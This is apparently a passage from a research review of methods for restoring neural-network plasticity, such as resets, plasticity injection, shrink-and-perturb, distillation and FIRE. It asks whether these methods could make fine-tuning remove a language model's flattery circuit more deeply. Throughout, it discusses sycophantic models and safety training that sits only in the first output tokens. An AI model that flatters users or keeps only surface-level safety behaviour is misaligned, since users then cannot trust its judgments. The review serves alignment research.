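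Under the proposal, the developer pretrains a network, restores its plasticity once and then fine-tunes it. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, followed this order with image classifiers. They replaced the 5%, 10% or 25% of pretrained weights nearest to zero, on the theory that these contribute little and get negligible gradients. In their smallest network, the best setting raised accuracy on photographs of textures from 57.9% to 60.4%. On brain scans and pictures of fruit, it made no significant difference. The texture result is weak because its p-value of 0.038 comes from the best of twelve settings. That setting also may have changed the network very little, since it replaced each small weight with the average pretrained weight, which is usually close to zero.

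Recycling idle units would leave a flattery circuit intact. Fine-tuning might use the recycled units to build a mechanism for frank answers, but the network could still compute flattering ones.

### Plasticity injection

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, go further and leave the whole of the old network in place. At some point in training, they freeze the network h_θ and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialized one, with weights θ′₁ and θ′₂. From then on, the output is

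h_θ(x) + h_θ′₁(x) − h_θ′₂(x)

and they train only θ′₁. At the moment of injection the two copies cancel for every input x, so the outputs do not change. Suppose the old network outputs 3.0 for some action and each new copy outputs 0.4. The total is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.0. If the right answer turns out to be 1.0, the trainable copy has to learn to output −1.6. The old network still computes 3.0, and the new one offsets it. Anyone who deletes the two added terms gets the 3.0 back.

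In practice, Nikishin and colleagues inject only into the last two of the network's five layers, because an entire new network would have to relearn how to process the screen image. The first three layers continue to train, so the frozen part's inputs gradually change even though its weights stay fixed.

The method was tested on 57 Atari games with a variant of DQN, using one injection a quarter of the way through training. The aggregate score was about 20% higher than with resets, shrink-and-perturb or a widened network, none of which differed significantly from the untreated agent. Injection doesn't cause a temporary drop in performance, because it initially leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it does require more memory and training time.

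Injection can also help diagnose why training has stalled. The ordinary agent had stopped improving in both of the games Phoenix and Assault. Injection doubled its final score in Phoenix, which suggests that lost plasticity was the obstacle there. It made no difference in Assault, where the agent had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before, so the problem was exploration. A developer could run a similar test on a language model by fine-tuning it on frank reviews with and without an injection. If the injected model learned no better, lost plasticity was probably not the obstacle.

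An injection would not make the training any deeper, though. The model would have plenty of plasticity, but it would keep its old way of judging stories and add a correction on top. Developers already train many language models in a similar way. Nikishin and colleagues point to low-rank adaptation, which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small addition to its weight matrices.

### Resets and the replay buffer

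Resetting whole layers removes working computation along with the rest. The best-known use of such resets is in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022). They define "primacy bias" as an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme demonstration, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. The robot had still not recovered almost a million steps later. Weight decay did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

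In another experiment, an agent that trained too heavily on its data did badly. A freshly initialized network learned the task quickly from the experience that agent had collected. So the data were good enough, but the old network could not learn from them.

Their remedy is to reinitialize the last layers, or the entire network, at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. They applied it to three agents. The table gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The maximum score on the robot tasks is about 1,000.

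| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Interval | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 simulated-robot tasks | All | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 simulated-robot tasks from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets can hurt a healthy agent. With one update per step of experience, the SAC agent scored 500 without resets and 401 with them. With 32 updates per step, it scored 301 without resets and 651 with them. The number of layers reset also matters. Resetting the whole SPR network noticeably hurt its Atari scores, probably because much of what that agent has learned is in its earlier layers.

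After each reset, the agent's performance drops sharply. In a task where the agent had been doing well, it returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. It can recover so fast because the buffer still holds records of the situations it was in, the actions it took, the rewards it got and what happened next. The network can relearn the erased behavior from these records without playing through everything again. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

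Even a short collapse in performance could be dangerous in a real robot. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Castro da Silva, 2026) avoids this by keeping two networks. One acts while the other learns from a shared buffer. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the active network, and the one that has been learning takes over. On four simulated-robot tasks, the area under the learning curve was about 38% larger than for an ordinary SAC agent and 12% larger than with standard resets. At one update per step, standard resets made performance collapse almost immediately, while AltNet had no such drops. A language-model developer has an easier problem, since the company can keep serving the old model until the new one is ready, so the drop adds only computing time.

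Choosing what to use as the buffer is harder. The obvious counterpart for a language model is its pretraining text. Relearning all of it after a full reset would take about as much compute as pretraining did, though a partial reset might need only a sample. The old model could also serve as the buffer if the reset model learned to reproduce its outputs.

Both substitutes, pretraining text and the old model's answers, contain flattery along with the chemistry, so a model that relearned from them could learn the flattery again. The developer would have to find the flattery in the relearning data and remove or correct it. Replay buffers mostly avoid this problem because they record what happened in the game, and those records remain true whatever the agent later learns to do.

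### Shrink-and-perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a milder kind of damage for their warm-started classifiers. Before each new round of training, shrink-and-perturb changes every weight to

θ ← λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is random noise. In practice they take the noise from a scaled-down, randomly initialized network. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives the rule in the form λθ + γθ_init, with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1.

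Consider two weights, 2.0 and 0.05, and suppose that the random network has 0.3 and −0.5 in the same positions. Then

2.0 → 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.83

0.05 → 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.03

The large weight has shrunk but is still dominant, so anything that depended on it survives in a weaker form. The small weight has changed sign, and anything that depended on it is gone.

Shrinking the weights erases very little by itself. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, multiplying the weights in all L layers by λ multiplies the outputs by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, class scores of 5 and 2 become 1.08 and 0.43. The network still picks the same class, but its confidence falls from 95% to 66%. This raises the loss on examples it has already learned, so their gradients grow. In an ordinary warm start, new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones, and Ash and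 Adams suggest that the method works by making these gradients more equal.

Normalization layers in large language models would cancel much of the effect of shrinking the weights, so shrinking would mostly act like a higher learning rate. Only the noise would be likely to damage a flattery circuit directly, mainly in the parts that depend on small weights.

When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.6 was as accurate as starting from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ did better than starting from scratch. Immediately after shrinking, an 18-layer network kept its accuracy unless the shrinking was extreme, and a simpler network began to lose accuracy only when λ was below about 0.6. Noise without shrinking damaged what the network had learned, made training much longer and still didn't fully close the accuracy gap with starting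 from scratch.

Ash and Adams also trained networks on one image dataset and then on part of another, which is closer to fine-tuning. When the second dataset was small, starting from the trained weights was often better than starting fresh, and shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as the better of the two. Value fine-tuning usually involves a small dataset, so these results give little reason to expect higher scores from shrinking the weights first. Shrinking might still make the change deeper, which accuracy doesn't measure.

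### Distilling into a fresh network

A developer can also discard the old weights and train a fresh network to reproduce the old one's outputs. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, support this approach with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers for 1,000 passes on altered data, for example with wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and then for another 1,500 on clean data. The networks fitted the clean training images almost perfectly but stayed worse on test images. Igl and colleagues then trained a fresh student to predict the class the damaged network chose for each training image, without showing it the true labels. The student's test accuracy was as good as if its teacher had trained on clean data all along.

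So the damage was in the network's features, while its answers on the training images were still fine. Igl and colleagues think a network tends to reuse old features if they are relevant to the new data, even when better ones are possible. To test this, they first trained networks on data with varying amounts of corruption. They then trained only a new last layer on clean data to measure how useful the resulting features were, and afterwards continued training the whole network. Networks whose features supported about 60% accuracy were clearly worse in the end, while features that supported only about 30% did little lasting harm.

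This could be a problem for value fine-tuning, because a feature that detects what a user wants to hear is useful for much more than flattery, and ordinary training would probably reuse it. That could happen even without a loss of plasticity. The networks with the least useful early features learned the clean data well, and Igl and colleagues take this as evidence against dead or saturated units as the main cause.

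Their method for reinforcement learning, called ITER, repeats the following cycle:

1. Train the current network (the teacher) with an ordinary algorithm, in their case PPO.
2. Initialize a student at random.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates on the data the teacher is learning from.
4. Replace the teacher with the student.

For the action probabilities, the student's loss is

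E_s[ KL( π_teacher(·|s) ‖ π_student(·|s) ) ]

where s is a situation the agent meets and π gives the probability of each action. The weight on this term and on the matching of values falls to zero during the distillation, while the student also learns from rewards. This helps to prevent a drop at the changeover. Igl and colleagues simply lengthened the distillation until no drop remained.

ITER scored higher than PPO alone in mazes of connected rooms, with the largest gains in the mazes with the most rooms. It also raised average performance on unseen levels of six video games. In one game, Climber, performance on the training levels did not improve, so the gain on unseen levels came from better generalization. All the agents in the video-game tests used weight decay, so weight decay alone evidently had not solved the problem.

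No part of an old flattery circuit could survive in the student's weights. But the student learns whatever the teacher does on the distillation data, so a flattering teacher would produce a flattering student. The teacher would first have to give frank answers, and ordinary fine-tuning may well achieve that. The student could then learn those answers without inheriting the flattery circuit still hidden in the teacher. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gives some support for this, since a randomly initialized student trained on the same outputs was slow to relearn Korean. In language models, researchers have also tried adding noise to the old weights before distillation, to use less compute than starting from random weights.

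### Moving weights to the nearest orthonormal matrix

FIRE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, alters every weight matrix but tries to preserve as much of it as possible. For a matrix W, it looks for the closest matrix W̃ whose columns are at right angles to one another and have length one:

minimize ‖W − W̃‖²_F, subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

This is an old problem with an exact solution, which comes from the polar decomposition of W:

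W̃* = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

The solution keeps the directions along which W acts and sets every singular value to one. If W scales one direction by 5 and another by 0.1, W̃* scales both by 1. FIRE has the same aim as Parseval regularization, but it changes the weights once, between two datasets, and leaves training unconstrained afterward. Under simplifying assumptions, Han and colleagues prove that matrices closer to orthonormal put tighter limits on the curvature of the loss, keep the features' effective rank higher and even out the activity of the units.

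Computing the solution exactly is expensive for large matrices. FIRE instead divides W by its overall size ‖W‖_F and repeats the step

X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX)

which moves each singular value toward one. Han and colleagues got good results with five repetitions, and the whole procedure added less than 1% to training time. Five steps can stop well short of the exact solution. In the example above, the weak direction ends at about 0.15 and the strong one at about 1, so the ratio between them falls from 50 to roughly 7.

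On vision tasks, Han and colleagues trained three networks on a tenth of their data and then on all of it. They also tried adding the data in ten stages and adding new classes in twenty stages. In the two-stage test, FIRE gave the two convolutional networks higher accuracy than every alternative, including full resets, shrink-and-perturb, L2 Init and Parseval regularization. On a small vision transformer, a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink each weight did better than FIRE. Each full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy, while FIRE caused little or none.

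In reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues intervened once, halfway through training, and started every method from the same checkpoint and replay buffer. On three Atari games, FIRE did better than shrink-and-perturb. It beat a full reset in one game and roughly matched it in the other two. On three simulated humanoid tasks, shrink-and-perturb was competitive. Plasticity injection did poorly throughout, although it had come out ahead on 57 games in the earlier study. Han and colleagues chose Atari games with severe plasticity loss and used a high replay ratio, which may explain the difference.

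In all of these tests, the old data remained available. Han and colleagues also applied FIRE to a small language model, but its second round of training still included the original text. So the results do not show how much a network would retain after FIRE if it then trained only on frank reviews.

These methods might deepen value fine-tuning by restoring plasticity or by destroying the old circuit, and FIRE could help to show which. Of the methods whose weight changes Han and colleagues measured, FIRE moved the weights least and brought them closest to orthonormal. If lost plasticity keeps fine-tuning shallow, FIRE should do at least as well as methods that damage the network more. If the old circuit has to be destroyed, a fresh student should resist relearning far better than a model treated with FIRE. An experimenter could test this by applying both methods to the same flattering model,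 giving both resulting models the same frank training, and then measuring how readily each relearns flattery.

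## Whether language models lose plasticity in pretraining

Restoring a language model's plasticity can only help if pretraining has reduced it. Small networks lost plasticity mostly when their training data changed over time, but a language model is usually pretrained on one huge, well-mixed body of text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that earlier tests on text used artificial data or only a few tasks. Their multilingual experiment is the most direct test so far.

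### The decline in small models

They trained eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. Each model cycled through English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. They reset the optimizer before each language, so stale running averages in Adam could not explain a decline.

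At first, training on other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. The score improved by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. Eventually every model's score began to get worse, right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model.

The effect is small enough that other influences can hide it. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added more probes within each cycle, they found that the results depended a good deal on which language came just before the probe. In the 5-million-parameter model, the area under the Vietnamese loss curve was 3.03 after English and 3.08 after Russian, a gap of 1.7%. To reduce this noise, they used only the probes after Chinese, German and Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese, and averaged neighboring results.

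A worse score also doesn't necessarily mean slower learning, because the area under the curve depends on both where the Vietnamese loss starts and how fast it falls. A model that had lost some features useful for Vietnamese would score worse even if it learned at the same speed. The longest runs also repeated data, since each language's training set held only 100 billion tokens.

Abrupt switches between languages are unusual in real pretraining, so the researchers also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models declined too. The largest, with 27 million parameters, fell back to its initial score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time. This is the best evidence that ordinary pretraining can reduce plasticity, but 475 billion tokens is about 17,000 per parameter, far more than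 developers normally use.

No internal measure that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested consistently tracked the decline. The average weight in the 106-million-parameter model shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its score worsened. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew while the score was still improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became dormant, but dormancy did not increase after the fifth cycle in the 12-million-parameter model, which declined more severely. Some attention layers came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text or concentrate it on a few tokens, but these changes did not match the decline either.

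### When larger models would start to decline

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the point at which each model's score was best and fitted a formula to the eight results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of non-embedding parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks a model completes before its decline starts. For a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The paper also applies the formula to 7 billion parameters and gets about 9 trillion tokens. The last row below extends the calculation beyond what the paper reports.

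| Non-embedding parameters | Start of decline in the experiment | Start of decline from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
| 12 million | 30 billion | 47 billion |
| 53 million | 270 billion | 160 billion |
| 314 million | 590 billion | 690 billion |
| 1 billion | not tested | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | not tested | 9 trillion |
| 70 billion | not tested | 60 trillion |

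A model ten times larger can train on only 6.7 times as much text before the decline. Larger models can therefore take more text in total but less per parameter, about 860 tokens at 70 billion parameters compared with the 1,900 observed at 314 million.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. Both are open models from Meta. By the formula, Llama-2-7B had seen about a fifth of the tokens at which its decline would start. Llama-3-8B was well past that point, which would be about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have seen only a quarter of the tokens needed. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and newer models may have trained on more.

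These figures for large models are very uncertain. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 220 times larger than the largest one in the fit. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the eight data points don't rule out an exponent of one, which would make the delay proportional to size. If the exponent is off by one standard error in either direction, the decline at 70 billion parameters would start at roughly 28 or 130 trillion tokens. Even that range assumes that the same power law holds at that size, and that a formula fitted to training on one language after another also applies to mixed text.

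A model learns Vietnamese best at the start of the decline, so passing that point does not make it hard to train either. The 27-million-parameter model peaked after about 80 billion tokens and did not fall back to its first score until 320 billion. Llama-3-8B may therefore still learn nearly as well as it ever did.

Llama-2-7B raises another problem for the proposal. Qi and colleagues found that its safety training was concentrated in the first few output tokens. If the formula is even roughly right, the model had not started to lose plasticity, so its shallow safety training needs a different explanation.

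### Overtraining and sensitive weights

Springer and colleagues found a related problem in a larger model. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but the fine-tuned versions did not. The model fine-tuned after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one fine-tuned after 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as much text. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

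Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their formula, which puts the start of the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger. But Springer and colleagues traced the damage to weights that had become too sensitive to changes, which is a different fault from weights that fail to change.

They pretrained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models. Up to a point, the benefits of longer pretraining outweighed the added fragility. Beyond that point, more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse.

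A simple case shows why this can happen. Springer and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a target matrix. The network learns the target's features (its singular values) one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that noise of variance γ² then disturbs every weight. Learning feature n changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n)σ_n

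where d is the width of the network and σ_n is the strength of the feature. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the first term is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 can then lower the loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.75. Every feature gives the noise another direction in which to do harm, and the later features are too weak to make up for it.

A network that has lost plasticity learns too little from a given amount of training. An overtrained network may learn readily, but it forgets too much for a given change in its weights. Either can score badly after fine-tuning, so a developer can't identify the fault from the final score alone. The remedies also conflict. Adding noise, as shrink-and-perturb does, may help a network that has stopped learning, but would further damage one with sensitive weights, for which the usual advice is to take smaller steps.

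But smaller steps can keep the model from fully learning the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pretraining eventually made the model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of them. On two, it eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the sensitivity to the lowering of the learning rate η that usually comes toward the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. If the loss along some direction x is ½ax², a gradient step multiplies x by (1 − ηa), which shrinks x only when the curvature a is below 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharply curved regions, and cutting the rate to a tenth allows ten times the curvature.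 Language models are trained with Adam and small batches of data, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

Two open models still fit this account. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, an estimate of sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the developers lowered it. The amount SmolLM3-3B forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same stage. This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. The falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small pretraining runs, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models.

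Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", meaning that they learn new features and forget old ones more easily. This is nearly the opposite of what the proposal assumes. Their finding may not contradict the Vietnamese results, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each task. Their models therefore never went through the final learning rate decay that seems to make finished models so easy to disturb.

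The same study includes one of the few measurements of how far fine-tuning changes a model internally. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. They found the main directions along which each model's activations vary and computed the average angle between those directions before and after fine-tuning. Higher learning rates rotated the directions further and caused more forgetting. Within a single update, the rotation grew in proportion to the length of the step, while the improvement in loss showed diminishing returns. A run with larger steps therefore rotates the directions further by the time it reaches the same loss.

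So a developer can already make fine-tuning change more of a model's internals by raising the learning rate, without restoring plasticity first. But this reduces the model's capability, and the angles don't show which computations changed, so a flattery circuit might still work after the rotation.

### Stronger weight decay in pretraining

Developers already use weight decay, one of the remedies for plasticity loss in small networks, when they pretrain language models, commonly at a strength of 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. Six of the twelve fine-tuning tasks required step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one was safety training. The table compares the strength that gave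 the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

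For the 4-billion-parameter model, they tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0, so its best value is a rough estimate.

The tradeoff is clearest in the longer OLMo-2 run. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered the base model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 61% to 60%. At 1.0, accuracy was 56%. Yet after fine-tuning, both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the model with the usual 0.1. The benefit of stronger weight decay in pretraining remained when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning on two of the reasoning tasks, for 216 fine-tuned models in all.

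It is less clear that stronger weight decay prevented a loss of plasticity. Even the longer run used only 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount at which the Vietnamese formula predicts a decline would start for a model of that size. These models had probably lost little plasticity, so stronger weight decay may instead have given fine-tuning a better starting point.

Han and colleagues suggest something similar. Simple classifiers could identify the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the activations of models trained with stronger weight decay. Fine-tuning might then work better because it can adjust features that are already well organized instead of learning as many new ones. If so, stronger weight decay could make value fine-tuning more effective but also shallower, since the training would reuse more of the model's existing features.

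Another of their measurements conflicts with the suspicion, from work on small networks, that low rank causes plasticity loss. In OLMo-2, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, and those models learned the new tasks better. Both findings could be right, since rank was measured in different parts of the network, but low rank alone isn't good evidence of damage.

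The safety task comes closest to value fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. They then gave each model 100 harmful prompts, and a separate model rated the harmfulness of every response from 0 to 4. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that the evidence favored stronger weight decay on every kind of task, including this one.

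The ratings measure how harmful a model's outputs are, not how deep its safety training goes, so a model could score close to zero just by learning to open with a refusal. A relearning test would suit these models because those in each group had the same safety examples and differ only in weight decay. If the models with stronger weight decay also took longer to relearn harmful answers, that would be the first good evidence that a more plastic base model makes safety training go deeper.

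Even then, stronger weight decay would help only developers who pretrain their own models.

### A deadline for learning one circuit

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports a much more severe loss of plasticity, but for a single narrow ability called induction. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, and it depends on attention heads in two layers working together. Dong trained small models from the open Pythia family on plain text for varying lengths of time, then switched them to a mixture in which half the data was passages with repeated tokens.

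In the 70-million-parameter model, induction took about 500 steps to appear when Dong made the switch immediately, and about 1,100 steps when he made it after 600 or 1,200 steps. When Dong waited 3,600 steps, induction did not appear in 4,400 further steps. Dong estimates that the deadline for switching is about 3,200 steps for this model, more than 6,000 for a 160-million-parameter model, and more than 8,000 for a 410-million-parameter model. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly throughout the wait, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the deadline pass.

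Dong's explanation is that the attention heads needed for induction were already being used for the plain text. During the wait, their attention became more concentrated. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it reads from, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on. When Dong reinitialized only the query and key weights of the 70-million-parameter model after a long wait, the model learned induction in all six runs. Reinitializing the value and output weights instead failed in all six runs, the same result as with no reset. Resetting the whole attention block did no better than resetting the query and key weights alone.

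This repair is far more precise than resetting whole layers, but the evidence for it is thin. Dong is an independent researcher working alone, the largest models in the study have 1.4 billion parameters, and many conditions had only two to six runs. The step counts come from continued training with far less text per step than real pretraining, so they can't be converted into a deadline for a commercial model.

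The deadline also depended on the data mixture. When repeated passages made up more than about 71% of the data, the 70-million-parameter model usually learned induction even after the long wait, without a reset. Value fine-tuning often consists almost entirely of examples of the desired behavior, so a developer may be able to teach a late circuit just by using enough of them. Also, a flattering model already has the circuit the developer wants to change. Resetting its queries and keys might break that circuit, but the value and output weights would remain, and Dong's experiment doesn't show how quickly further training would rebuild the circuit.

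## Resets in language-model post-training

Developers who want to change the values of an existing model need a way to restore plasticity in weights that are already trained. A few research groups have tried resets on pretrained language models. Most used them to repair damage from later training and evaluated the results on math problems and other tests of ability.

### Repairing a model after too much supervised training

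Developers often run supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. *When RL Fails after SFT* examines what happens when the first stage goes on too long. The researchers trained one version of EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, for 2 passes through 100,000 math examples and another for 32, far more than developers normally use. They left out weight decay and kept the learning rate constant so that overtraining would have its full effect.

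The overtrained model solved slightly more problems on one standard math test, 15.8% compared with 15.2%. But it had come to put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step. Its average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. If there were only two tokens to choose from, the likelier one would have a probability of about 99.6% at the lower entropy and 95.5% at the higher.

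This certainty can block reinforcement learning. The algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage

A = (R − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers to a problem are the same, none of them beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A flattering model would be stuck in the same way if it praised the story in all eight of its reviews, because there would be no frank review to reward.

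During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, but its weights moved less and its scores improved less. The researchers think overtraining had left it in a sharply curved region of the loss. Adam's steps do not grow with the overall size of the gradient, so if large gradients keep changing direction, the steps could mostly cancel out.

Their remedy, Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first averages every weight with its value in the base model:

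θ ← 0.5 θ_overtrained + 0.5 θ_base

The second finds the tokens where the overtrained model's entropy differs most from the base model's, many of which are logical connecting words. For each token it finds, Rejuvenation estimates how much each unit contributed to the token's score, then fully resets the weights of the top 1% of units to the base model's values.

The table shows average scores before and after reinforcement learning. Each average gives equal weight to a group of five math tests and a group of three tests of science and general knowledge.

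| Model before reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then averaging only | not reported | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, then averaging and unit reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| 2 passes, then averaging and unit reset | not reported | 17.6 |

Rejuvenation nearly halved the overtrained model's score at first, and reinforcement learning then more than tripled the lowered score. This gain of 12.1 points is larger than the method's benefit, because it is measured from the lowered score. The final score was 2.6 points higher than without the method. Averaging alone accounts for 2.1 of those points, and the unit reset added the other 0.5 at its best setting, which reset the top 1% of units. Resetting the top 0.5% or 4% gave final scores of 16.7 and 15.6, both lower than with averaging alone, so the evidence for the unit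 reset is weak.

Stopping after 2 passes would have worked about as well as the whole procedure. Rejuvenation slightly raised the final score of the model trained for 2 passes, but that model's math average fell from 20.0 to 18.9 while its average on the other tests rose from 14.1 to 16.3.

Rejuvenation made only a small difference in another experiment, which trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to handle customer-service requests. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained model averaged 53.9 overall with Rejuvenation and 52.5 without it, while the moderately trained model averaged 53.8. On airline requests, the overtrained model did better without Rejuvenation.

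It's also unclear how much of this is plasticity. The researchers define plasticity as a model's ability to improve through reinforcement learning, which depends on both the variety of its answers and how readily its weights can learn. Averaging with the base model restores variety, and that alone might explain the improvement. Fine-tuning both models on the same new supervised examples would help separate the two explanations, because neither model would have to come up with the good answers itself.

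### Resets during preference optimization

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference optimization shows primacy bias, the tendency to overfit early experience. They updated a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch of math data and then trained it normally on the rest. Its math scores never recovered. This resembles the earlier experiment with the four-legged robot, though the language model had far fewer updates on its first batch.

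Their method, LoRR, reuses each batch of questions three times. Each time, the model writes five new answers to every question, and a reward model picks the best and the worst to form a preference pair. LoRR mixes these pairs with pairs from the original dataset. Before training on them, it changes the weights to

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_start

with α = 0.5. The loss then combines preference optimization with ordinary supervised training on the better answer.

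LoRR averages the current weights with those of the model at the start of preference optimization, which in most of the experiments was an instruction-tuned model. It adds no noise, and by default it changes only the matrices that carry the attention heads' outputs back into the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues call this weight change "shrink and perturb", but it differs from the rule that Ash and Adams proposed under that name, which shrinks weights toward zero and adds random noise.

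On six math tests, the Llama model averaged 25.6 before training and 26.1 after standard preference optimization. It reached 27.2 after three rounds without resets and 28.4 with LoRR. Using LoRR with SimPO, another preference algorithm, raised the average to 29.9. After 200 steps of ordinary training, 59% of the model's units counted as dormant, compared with 17% under LoRR.

The weight reset accounts for only part of the improvement. The next table shows results for different values of α, with the rest of LoRR unchanged, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and a harder set (MATH).

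| Setting | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 35.1 |
| Full return to the starting weights (α = 0) | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Half-and-half (α = 0.5) | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| No weight reset (α = 1) | 41.7 | 36.1 |

On GSM8K, the model gained 4.0 points without any weight reset, and the half-and-half reset added 1.3. On MATH, the reset contributed more than everything else did. Resetting fully to the starting weights each time erased nearly all the progress, and so did applying the half-and-half reset to whole layers, which gave a GSM8K score of 37.8. Rejuvenation averaged every weight and still helped, but the averaging happened only once and was followed by a long run of reinforcement learning.

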